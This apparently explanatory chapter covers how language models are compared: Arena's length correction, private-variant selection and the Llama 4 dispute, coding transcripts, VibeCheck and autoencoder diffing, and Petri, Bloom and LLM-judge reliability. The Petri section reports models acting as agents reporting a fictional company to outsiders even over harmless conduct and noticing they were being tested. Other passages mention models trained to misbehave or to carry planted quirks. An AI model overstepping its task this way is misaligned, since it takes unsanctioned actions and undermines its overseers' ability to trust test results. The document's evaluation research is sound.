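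where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how strongly length attracts votes. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter a great deal in an answer of 40 tokens and hardly at all in one of 520. The program then estimates γ from the votes along with the ratings. A model that wins only because it writes more gets a high score without the correction and a lower one with it.

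LMSYS corrected for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If the length difference between two answers is standardised in the usual way, an answer whose length relative to its rival's is one standard deviation above average would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

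The new ranking was closer to what experienced users had been saying, but this agreement doesn't prove them right. Answer lengths weren't assigned at random, so the regression can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of fuller explanation. LMSYS admits this, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Correcting for length may therefore penalise some models for real quality. A stronger test would ask voters to compare an answer with a version that an editor had cut to half the length while keeping the content.

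Whether to correct rankings for style depends on what the reader wants to know. The corrected ranking is probably more useful for choosing a model to check contracts, but someone who wants a companion may care about the qualities it discounts, especially since LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. The effects of style also vary with the task. When LMArena opened a ranking for web search in August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently there and left the correction out while it investigated.

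### Private variants and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Honest votes can still produce a misleading ranking if companies choose which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes and scraped Arena's site from January to March 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under code names. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 and Google tested 10 over the three months, while no university laboratory tested any. A company could withdraw the variants that did badly, and Arena published a score only for the one it released.

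Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score inflates the result, because every score contains some luck. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score is uncertain by about 22 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical copies of a model with 1,000 votes each, the luckiest copy would on average score about 22 points too high, and would appear to win 53% of votes against the other copies.

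The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of the findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. Arena replied that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is about right for the gain from luck alone. Larger gains require variants that really differ, in which case the company has found a version that voters like better. Arena considers that a benefit of testing, but Singh and colleagues worry that companies will fit their models to Arena's voters instead of making them better in general.

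They also tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena objected, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But this supports the complaint, because a company allowed to withdraw scores can keep the 1,069 and withdraw the 1,052. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference probably not due to luck alone.

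The dispute is also about data. Under an earlier version of LMArena's rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a company received its unreleased model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to companies with closed models. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the win rate would rise as much with human voters.

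Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and felt that Arena showed its models too rarely. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) puts the annual rate of revenue from these sales at 100 million dollars, eight months after the business began.

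### Llama 4 and the present rules

A company can submit one version of a model for human voting and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 it emerged that Meta's score on Arena came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version was different, so the votes were genuine but did not measure the model the public had. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for anyone to read and added the downloadable version to the site.

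Arena first replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it publishes only the released model's score, which stops companies from reporting their highest test result. This disappointed Willison, because a company can still test dozens of models and release whichever scored best. He also thought the public could learn something from the hidden scores about how well each company builds models.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a launch score for a model still in early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes remove much of the advantage a model gets from luck. If a lucky variant starts with 1,000 votes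 and a 22-point bonus, 2,000 new votes shrink that bonus to about 7 points.

Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had quietly disappeared from voting, when the official list had 47. Retirements can make rankings less reliable, because Bradley–Terry ratings compare two models through their common opponents, and retirements can leave fewer of those.

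But companies can still test as many private variants as Arena has room for and withdraw them without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to end withdrawals and to limit the number of variants a company can test at once, for example to three. A large lead on Arena is reliable evidence of what its voters prefer, but a ten-point lead for a new model is weak evidence, especially if its maker is known to test many variants.

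### What a vote leaves out

An Arena vote takes a visitor only a minute or two, but the method needs a great many visitors. A small team can run the same procedure on its own prompts in a few afternoons, though with fewer votes it should expect to detect only large differences between models.

A vote doesn't record the voter's reason. In *So What's the Vibe?*, a doctoral thesis on describing how models behave, Dunlap (2026) calls users' preferences "noisy and hard to decompose". If users choose a model's old version over its new one in 55% of votes, the new one might be colder, wordier or more often wrong, and the total wouldn't show which.

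Most votes also concern a new conversation with an unfamiliar model. To include more context, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into blind comparisons partway through since March 2026. Visitors' requests in these chats are longer and harder, but the votes contained two biases that Arena had not corrected for before. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns, perhaps because they liked a familiar style. Arena now estimates and removes both effects, much as it does with the effect of length. This makes the ranking fairer, but someone who has talked to one model for months may care about that continuity of style.

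### Codebooks and double coding

To find out what has changed, researchers have to read the conversations and describe them consistently. Social scientists do this with a codebook, a list of defined categories. Each entry needs a name, a definition, a rule for when to apply it, a rule for when not to, a clear example and a near miss. Coders need the near miss most, because they seldom disagree about clear examples.

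A careful study usually begins with two people reading a few dozen transcripts without preset categories and noting whatever strikes them. They draft the codebook from these notes. Each then codes the same new sample alone, without knowing which model or version wrote it. They calculate their agreement, discuss every case on which they differed, and revise the definitions. They then code another new sample, since they have already discussed the answers to the old one. Once agreement is good enough, with a kappa of perhaps 0.7 or 0.8, they divide the remaining transcripts between them but both code a fifth of them, to check that they still apply the definitions in the same way.

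Suppose that two coders mark 60 transcripts for "the model tries to end the conversation". The first marks 30 and the second 18, with 15 in common. They agree on 70% of the transcripts, but kappa is only 0.40. When they compare notes, they find that they interpreted "tries" differently. The first coder counted remarks such as "let me know if you'd like more detail", which the second regarded as politeness. They add a rule that an offer of further help doesn't count. On 60 new transcripts, they mark 17 and 16, with 14 in common, and kappa rises to 0.79.

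Some qualitative researchers object to this procedure because they regard interpretation as the reader's contribution, and think that agreement between coders often shows only that the categories have become shallow. The objection has some force for long accounts of a model's character, but much less for claims that a new version does something more often than the old one, because those claims depend on counts that other people need to be able to repeat.

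Systematic reading of this kind is becoming more common in AI evaluation, though the published accounts often leave out the codebook. In its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes asking four models whether they endorse its constitution, which sets out how the company wants them to behave, and collecting 25 answers for each version of the question. When asked directly, Mythos Preview said "yes" in the first sentence of all 25 answers. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in only 48% of its answers, and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Every endorsement from Mythos Preview also raised the problem that a model is being asked to judge the document that shaped it, as did 13 of 25 answers from Opus 4.6. Two readers might well disagree about whether a passing remark counts as raising this problem, though they would hardly ever disagree about whether a first sentence contains "yes".

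The boundaries between categories can create an apparent trend. Anthropic also sorted conversations between two copies of the same model by main topic. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about "uncertainty", but much of this was uncertainty about the model's own experience. In one opening message that Anthropic prints, Mythos Preview asks the other copy what its experience is like right now, which a different coder could reasonably file under consciousness. The newer model may discuss consciousness less, or it may discuss it with more doubt. Allowing two labels per conversation, or publishing the definitions, would have helped readers tell which.

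A definition that everyone applies in the same way can still measure the wrong thing. In June 2026 Arena began to score AI agents on signals from real working sessions. One of these, "steerability", measured how often a model fixed a mistake once the user had corrected it. Human coders could have applied this rule with perfect agreement, but it gave no credit for getting things right the first time. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while a model that made one mistake and failed to fix it would score 0%. Arena noticed the problem and rewrote the rule on 30 September to cover every turn it could judge. Less than two weeks later it replaced the rule for recovery from failed computer commands, which had a similar flaw.

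The time spent on coding is mostly reading time. If a transcript takes ten minutes, 400 of them take about 67 hours, and double-coding a fifth of them adds about 13 more. The information lost in coding is mainly what the codebook omits. Counting interruptions or refusals also discards the order of events, so a conversation that recovered from a bad start can look the same as one that started well and then got worse. Coders can limit these losses by keeping an "other" category with written notes and by reading some randomly chosen transcripts without the codebook.

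### A test of whether Mythos Preview winds conversations down early

An expert's description of a model can also suggest a test. According to Anthropic, staff using the chat interface noticed that Mythos Preview tends to wind conversations down, or to attempt a final word, earlier than the user expects, even on pleasant topics that seem to engage it. A test could compare how early two versions of a model do this. Only Anthropic and its partners could run it on Mythos Preview, but it would work for any pair of versions.

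The testers first have to define the behaviour. A "closing move" could be any sentence that treats the conversation as finished, or suggests finishing it, before the user shows any sign of wanting to stop. A farewell would count, and so would "that feels like a good place to leave it". An offer of further help would not count, nor would an answer that ends without comment. They then record whether the model makes a closing move in any of its first ten replies in each conversation.

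They then write 150 opening messages and nine follow-ups for each, before either model has answered anything. The topics should be ones people could happily discuss for an hour, such as a quarrel with a sister or the plot of a novel. A request to convert 40 dollars into euros has a natural end, where any model should stop. Mythos Preview and the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, get the same messages, system prompt and settings. Without Opus 4.6 for comparison, the testers could find closing moves in a third of conversations and not know whether this was new.

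A model's writing style can reveal its identity. Anthropic mentions that Mythos Preview often uses the words "wedge" and "genuinely" and Commonwealth spellings, while Opus 4.6 tends to answer emotional messages with numbered advice under bold headings. To hide the models' identities, the testers should remove the formatting, standardise the spelling, shuffle the transcripts and recruit coders who have used neither model. They should also ask the coders to guess which model wrote each transcript, to check whether the identities stayed hidden.

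With 150 conversations for each model, the test has slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%. The testers also need to decide what would count against the claim. They might agree that a difference of less than 10 percentage points is too small for users to care about. If the whole 95% interval for the difference is above zero, the result supports the claim that Mythos Preview does this more than Opus 4.6. If the whole interval is below 10 points, the result refutes the claim that the difference is large enough to matter. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The table shows three invented results.

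| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 150 | 52 of 150 | +15 points (+5 to +25) | Supported |
| 30 of 150 | 40 of 150 | +7 points (−3 to +16) | Undecided |
| 30 of 150 | 29 of 150 | −1 point (−10 to +8) | Refuted |

Writing this down in advance matters most for the middle row, where a tester who already believed the claim would be tempted to treat a seven-point rise as confirmation, and a sceptic would be tempted to dismiss it.

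The scripted test can't measure whether the model stops earlier than the user expects, which is part of the claim, because it doesn't involve a real user. The scripted follow-ups may also seem flat, and a model might reasonably try to close a conversation with someone who keeps writing "tell me more". A second, smaller study could ask volunteers to bring their own topics, talk to one of the two models without knowing which, and press a button when they would be content to stop. The testers would count the conversations in which the model tried to close before the volunteer pressed the button. If that happened no more often with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, staff were probably noticing something that both models do.

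### How Anthropic's own count compares

Anthropic's figure of 55%, from conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview, already meets several of these conditions. The company fixed the set-up, used slightly different wordings of one open-ended instruction, and ran 200 conversations for each of several models, including Opus 4.6. With 200 conversations, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

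The count records the state each conversation was in after 30 turns, but the claim is about when the model first tries to stop. The copies had no task and no way to leave, so a model that said goodbye at turn 8 and one that said it at turn 28 could both end up in circular talk about being unable to finish.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also less clear than it looks. Anthropic reports that 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to exchanges of single emojis, which could be a different habit or another way of winding down. In the sample conversation Anthropic prints from Mythos Preview, the copies exchange handshake emojis while trying to say goodbye, and the last message shown is a single turtle emoji. A coder would need a rule to decide whether this is a failure to conclude or a collapse into emojis, but Anthropic gives neither its definitions nor any figure for agreement.

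Anthropic could learn more from the transcripts it already has. Two coders, not told which model was talking, could mark the turn of the first closing move in each of the 400 conversations from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. This would take some weeks of part-time reading and require no new conversations. If the first closing moves came no earlier in Mythos Preview's conversations than in Opus 4.6's, the 55% would no longer be much reason to believe the staff's impression, although the model might still behave differently with people.

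The full test takes longer. At five minutes per transcript, two coders would need 50 hours between them for the 300 scripted conversations, after the days spent on definitions and prompts. They would then have tested one sentence of a chapter that contains dozens of claims. The test also covers only ten replies at a time, so it would not detect a change over several weeks that a user who talks to the model every evening might notice, such as the model becoming quicker to say goodnight.

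Some of what the staff noticed would be hard to fit into any definition. After one user pointed out the habit, Mythos Preview tried to avoid a closing line by breaking off mid-sentence. When the user asked whether it had been cut off, it said it had stopped on purpose. The reply contains no farewell, and the user had already brought up endings, so under the rule above a coder would have to record no closing move and describe the rest under "other".

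## Automated methods for describing differences between models

Testing by hand whether a model has a particular habit is slow, and someone has to notice the habit first. Since 2024, researchers have built software that does much of both jobs. One language model reads answers from two models and proposes differences between them, and other language models check those proposals on more answers than a person would have time to read.

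### How VibeCheck works

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a program of this kind that several later systems build on. The program needs a set of prompts, each model's answer to every prompt, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of answers, five pairs at a time, and lists traits on which the answers differ. Each trait has a low end and a high end, such as formal and friendly. GPT-4o then merges traits that mean the same thing and keeps about ten.

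Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, act as judges on a larger set of pairs. They report which answer is higher on each trait, or that there is no difference. Each judge compares every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as no difference. The program combines the two judges' verdicts into a score of 1 if model A's answer is higher, −1 if model B's is, and 0 otherwise. If one judge picks A and the other reports no difference, the score is 1.

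The program drops a trait if the judges' verdicts have a kappa below 0.2, or if the trait hardly separates the models. Separability is

(pairs in which A is higher − pairs in which B is higher) ÷ all pairs,

and its size must be at least 0.05. If A is friendlier in 40 of 100 pairs and B in 15, friendliness scores 0.25. The program then tries to work out from the remaining traits which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o studies the pairs it got wrong and looks for differences that are not yet on the list. This usually goes on for three rounds.

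Dunlap and colleagues think a useful trait should also predict users' preferences, but the program keeps traits that don't. It only measures the connection between traits and preferences, using a formula like the one Arena uses to correct for length, with a separate coefficient for each trait.

Both thresholds are lenient. A model can pass the second by being the friendlier one in only five more pairs out of 100 than its rival. In a comparison of Llama 3 with two other models, the judges' kappa was 0.62 for humour but only 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns. Counting can settle a question about pronouns, and Dunlap and colleagues' count showed that Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often.

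### VibeCheck's findings and how they compare with people's

Dunlap and colleagues tested whether VibeCheck finds the differences people notice by comparing its results with an earlier study, in which 200 people read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans to the same questions. That study listed ten differences, and VibeCheck found eight of them, according to the paper's matches. Some of these matches are loose. For example, the paper pairs "GPT includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with people's observation that GPT refuses to answer questions outside its knowledge, which is a different behaviour. Three of VibeCheck's ten traits were versions of "GPT's answers are longer and more detailed".

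One of the two differences it missed was that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. The omission is serious because a user would probably care more about invented facts than about tone. It is also predictable, since GPT-4o can detect formality from the text alone, but detecting a false answer requires knowledge of the subject. The comparison was also fairly easy, because people and GPT-3.5 write much less alike than two versions of the same model do.

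VibeCheck is best known for its analysis of Llama-3-70B, which ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena in 2024. People wondered whether the model's manner was winning it votes. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics, and that voters tended to prefer answers with these traits. A second comparison used mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and the larger Llama-3-405B had solved. Llama split even simple sums into labelled steps and explained each one at length, while GPT-4o was briefer. These findings are not a sound basis for choosing a model today, but they show how detailed such a program's descriptions can be.

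The table shows how often the traits identified which model wrote an answer and how often they predicted the preferred answer. The last column is the more popular model's overall win rate, which is roughly how often someone would predict the preferred answer by always picking that model.

| Comparison | Author identified | Preference predicted | Always betting on the more popular model |
|---|---|---|---|
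| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, all prompts | 80% | 59% | 50% |
| The same, science and coding prompts | 69% | 57% | 56% |
| The same, writing and chat prompts | 77% | 62% | 57% |
| News summaries, Command X and TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| Image captions, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | 80% |

VibeCheck is much better at telling models apart than at explaining why people prefer one of them. Its predictions for the summaries and the mathematics were no better than always guessing the more popular model, although the formula was at a disadvantage because its only inputs were the traits. The preferences in the last three rows came from LLM judges rather than people.

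The paper's abstract gives 61% for predicting Arena users' preferences, but its table gives 59.34% for the full three-round program. The higher figure, 61.11%, came from a list of ten traits that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers. With 839 test pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so the program and the list did about equally well. Reading the answers helped the program recognise Llama (80%, against 72% for the list) but did not help it predict the votes.

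Even a trait that predicts votes may not be what voters liked. Dunlap and colleagues point out that an accurate answer can seem more engaging because it is clear and relevant, and the formula would then give weight to engagement. They also warn that running VibeCheck again can produce different traits.

### Report cards and sparse autoencoders

Other researchers have tried to describe a model in prose. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the "report cards" of Yang and colleagues (2024) as written summaries of a model's behaviour, based on its free-form answers and intended to supplement benchmark scores. An accurate paragraph is easier to use than a list of coefficients. Pope and colleagues object that neither report cards nor VibeCheck tests its descriptions rigorously enough.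 This is a little unfair to VibeCheck, which gives both models the same prompts and reports its accuracy on pairs it has not used before. But it has no safeguard against the false findings that come from testing many traits at once.

A newer approach doesn't ask a language model to think of the differences. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. If x is the model's internal state at one word, the autoencoder computes

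a = σ(Wx + b),

where W and b are numbers it learns in training and σ is a simple function that sets many values to zero. It learns to rebuild x from a while keeping nearly all the entries of a at zero, so each entry tends to stand for something a person can name, such as a mention of dogs. A language model writes the names after reading phrases that do and don't activate the feature.

One model's autoencoder can be used to study other models. Jiang and colleagues had a "reader", Llama 3.3 70B, process other models' answers to the same prompts, and recorded which of about 61,500 named features each answer activated. For each feature, they subtracted its frequency in one model's answers from its frequency in the other's. They renamed the 200 features with the largest differences, had a language model turn them into at most ten descriptions, and had an LLM judge check how often each description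 fitted.

On 1,000 chat prompts, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models, by about 20 percentage points. They also compared five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to end their responses with personalised offers such as "If you want me to explore [specific detail] more, let me know!" Many users will recognise both habits, though the researchers didn't compare their findings with users' reports.

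One test of the method used data with known differences, such as answers that a model had written in several tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for neither. The average was 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for film genres. These are good scores, but another language model assigned them, and some partial matches are hard to interpret. For example, one leading feature for an "organised" tone was "Q/A transition points in educational content".

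Jiang and colleagues report that their autoencoder method found larger differences than a VibeCheck-like baseline, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the baseline and found the two approaches about equally accurate. When one version of a Gemini model used more tables than another, the language model wrote that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up such tables. The language model's description is closer to how users talk, but the characters are easier to count.

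In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compare models in still finer detail by looking for small contexts in which one model generates the text more easily than another, such as the "were" in "if you were".

### Descriptions that fail on new answers

A language model asked to name a difference between two sets of answers will name one even if none exists. Pope and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. They compare a model before and after some change, and sort the prompts by topic. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second model then reads that description and one new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the behaviour described for each version.

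They summarise the scores with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the version that should score higher, if the description is right, does score higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other version. A useless description has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If they tested 135 worthless descriptions at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass by luck. They therefore adjust for the number of descriptions, so that the expected share of false findings among those that pass is at most 5%.

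In one test, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt each of 36 personas, and ran the procedure four times for each. The procedure recovered the persona in every run, but the criterion was generous, since a run counted as a success if any of up to 35 descriptions matched. On average, 65% of the topics produced a match. Pope and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the matches, and report that it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

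The descriptions that did not name the persona are more worrying, because they still had an average AUC of 0.90 on new answers from the same topic, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. Most described a related but vaguer trait. Passing a strict blind test is therefore strong evidence that a description tracks a real change, but weaker evidence that it is the best account of what changed.

Results were more mixed for real changes to a model. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, 108 of 135 descriptions passed testing on one set of prompts. After an edit to a model's stored knowledge, a much narrower change, only about 41 of 135 passed. The other 94 came from the same procedure and presumably sounded just as plausible. The 41 that passed were weak too, with an average AUC of 0.63 on their own topic and 0.57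 on others. The number that passed also varied between runs, with a spread of 12 either way. Some of the 94 may describe real differences too small for the test to detect, but a reader would have no good reason to believe them.

How often a description holds matters as well as whether it holds. Kempf and colleagues had an LLM judge read both models' answers to 500 new prompts, and used the verdicts to calculate two numbers:

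frequency = prompts on which the behaviour appears ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the description names the right model ÷ prompts on which the behaviour appears

They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice to make it behave badly in general. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 prompts. Combining accuracy and frequency into a single score, such as the difference between the two models' rates, would give 3.4 points. A trait that appeared on every prompt but identified the right model only 51.7% of the time would get the same score, although it would be nearly useless for telling the models apart.

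### What the comparisons find and what they miss

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented, though users may have noticed them. The researchers confirmed the clearest changes by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. A person who tried five prompts on the preview would have had only about a 53% chance of seeing at least one table, and even then could not have said how much more common tables had become.

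Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 training examples from Tulu 3, an open model with public training data, for features that tended to occur together. They found that math prompts went with the word "hope" in the answers, which came from the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested the model on new prompts and found that it had learned to write the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even when such a problem was about coding. An attentive user might notice the phrase, but would be unlikely to guess that the named character had triggered it.

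The model trained on bad financial advice wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. Almost any user would have seen this difference, but the autoencoder method missed it, and only the method based on language models reported it.

Researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method detected this from 1,000 ordinary prompts. Both instead reported that the answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the training. The assumption was relevant to few of the prompts, and it seldom showed even in the answers to those. Somebody who suspected it could have written prompts to bring it out, so an expert's hunch can still help. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to compare two models' internal activity directly, which might reveal an assumption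 that never appears in the text. This requires access to the weights, which most users of commercial models don't have.

Programs that look at one pair of answers at a time also can't detect a lack of variety. If every story a model writes is about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, no single pair will show the repetition. A method that counts features over a whole set of answers could catch the repeated names if it had a feature for them. People have no agreed measure of variety. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) relied on what one of them called an "impression test", and needed to read anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds.

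### Petri and Bloom

Programs that compare existing answers can only find differences that the prompts brought out. An automated audit instead creates new situations, much as an expert does when exploring a model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that does this, mainly to look for misbehaviour such as deceiving the user.

A researcher gives Petri a "seed", a paragraph that describes a scenario and what to look for. One seed describes a user who believes his doctor is poisoning him, to test how the model responds to someone who may be paranoid. A language model called the auditor plays the user, invents documents and tools, and talks to the model under test over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model then reads the transcript, quotes the important passages, and rates it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities. The researcher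 gets a table of scores and the sorted transcripts.

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five language models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model under test. The scores amount to far fewer than 2,775 independent observations, because they all come from the same 111 scenarios. Anthropic asks readers to compare scores only between models. The absolute scores mean little, since most seeds don't try to elicit any particular behaviour.

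Petri found behaviour that a chat user would be unlikely to see. Some models, acting as agents inside a fictional company, tried to report it to outsiders for wrongdoing. They sometimes did so even when the documents stated that the "wrongdoing" was harmless, as when the company dumped clean water into the ocean. But people read the transcripts, thought of four possible causes, and designed the experiments that tested them. Anthropic writes that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

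The simulated users are not very lifelike. Petri's auditor asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as people in a large collection of real chats, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Such oddities can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that rejects implausible messages and rewrote many seeds. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. They also lowered several models' scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the temptations were now so well hidden that some models overlooked them. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

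Anthropic presents a second tool, Bloom, as a way to measure one behaviour closely, whereas Petri explores broadly. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios to test for it and estimates how often and how severely each model shows it (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours on 16 models.

Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* reports that Bloom's scores "correlate strongly" with human labels. Rubinlake labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with these labels, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest. Forty transcripts is a small sample. A measured correlation of 0.8, for example, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.89, and the best of 11 judges will usually owe some of its lead to luck. Rubinlake also reports that Bloom distinguished ordinary models from versions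 with a planted quirk in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, which concerned self-promotion, people read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the version with the quirk, so Bloom may have been right in all ten cases.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's measurements of Opus 5 confirmed only some of the staff's complaints, but such a mismatch doesn't show whether the measurements or the complaints were wrong. Staff had talked to the model about their own work, which would not have produced the same behaviour as a conversation with an auditor playing a poisoned patient.

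### How far to trust the judges

A consistent bias in an LLM judge can be mistaken for a difference between the models. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) cites work in which a model's win rate moved by up to 25 percentage points depending on whether its answers came first or second. Showing each pair in both orders, as VibeCheck does, cancels this bias on average. It doesn't remove a judge's preference for long answers or for text from its own model family, because those preferences don't depend on order.

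KC measured these faults without any human labels. He took good answers and damaged them, for instance by cutting the end, altering numbers or repeating sentences, so the original ought to win every time. He tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages, with ten original answers in each. His reliability score is

(0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × position bias),

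where consistency is the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. A further penalty for favouring padded answers applies only if the judge prefers them more than half the time, which it never did.

| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
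| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.550 |
| Average | 0.770 | – | 0.665 |

The text of *BabelJudge* gives the average reliability as 0.614, but its table gives 0.665, which is the correct average of the four scores. The text also says Swahili is 23 points below Hindi on reliability and argues that accuracy understates the problem. The reliability gap in the table is 16 points, or 23%, and the accuracy gap is 17.5 points, so accuracy shows the weakness in Swahili just as clearly.

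The consistency figures are the more useful result. Even in English, the judge changed its verdict in 37% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The position bias was small because the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled in the average. A ranking based on hundreds of pairs might still be reliable, but a single verdict from such a judge would not be. The judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 trials in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi, but the sample is too small to say much about the effect of length. Some of the damaged answers may also have been no worse, since altering the numbers does nothing to an answer that contains none. Larger judges would probably do better, but KC did not test any.

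Anthropic reports that when much stronger judges each scored the same Petri transcript twice, their two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. At 0.8, a judge's scores could be expected to correlate with anything else, even a perfect human judgement, at no more than about √0.8 = 0.89. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise the reliability to 0.95 but would not remove the judge's biases.

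Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about other companies' models. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10, and scored worrying transcripts too low. The two Claude judges agreed with each other most closely, which could mean that they were the most accurate or that they missed the same problems. Anthropic had also tuned the judging instructions for Claude Opus 4.1, so the comparison favoured that model.

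Small changes to a judge's instructions can alter its verdicts. Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes marked a transcript as "misaligned" even though it didn't meet the written definition, apparently because they had found something else worth flagging. Adding other categories, such as "disappointing", seemed to reduce the problem. Human coders need an "other" category for much the same reason.

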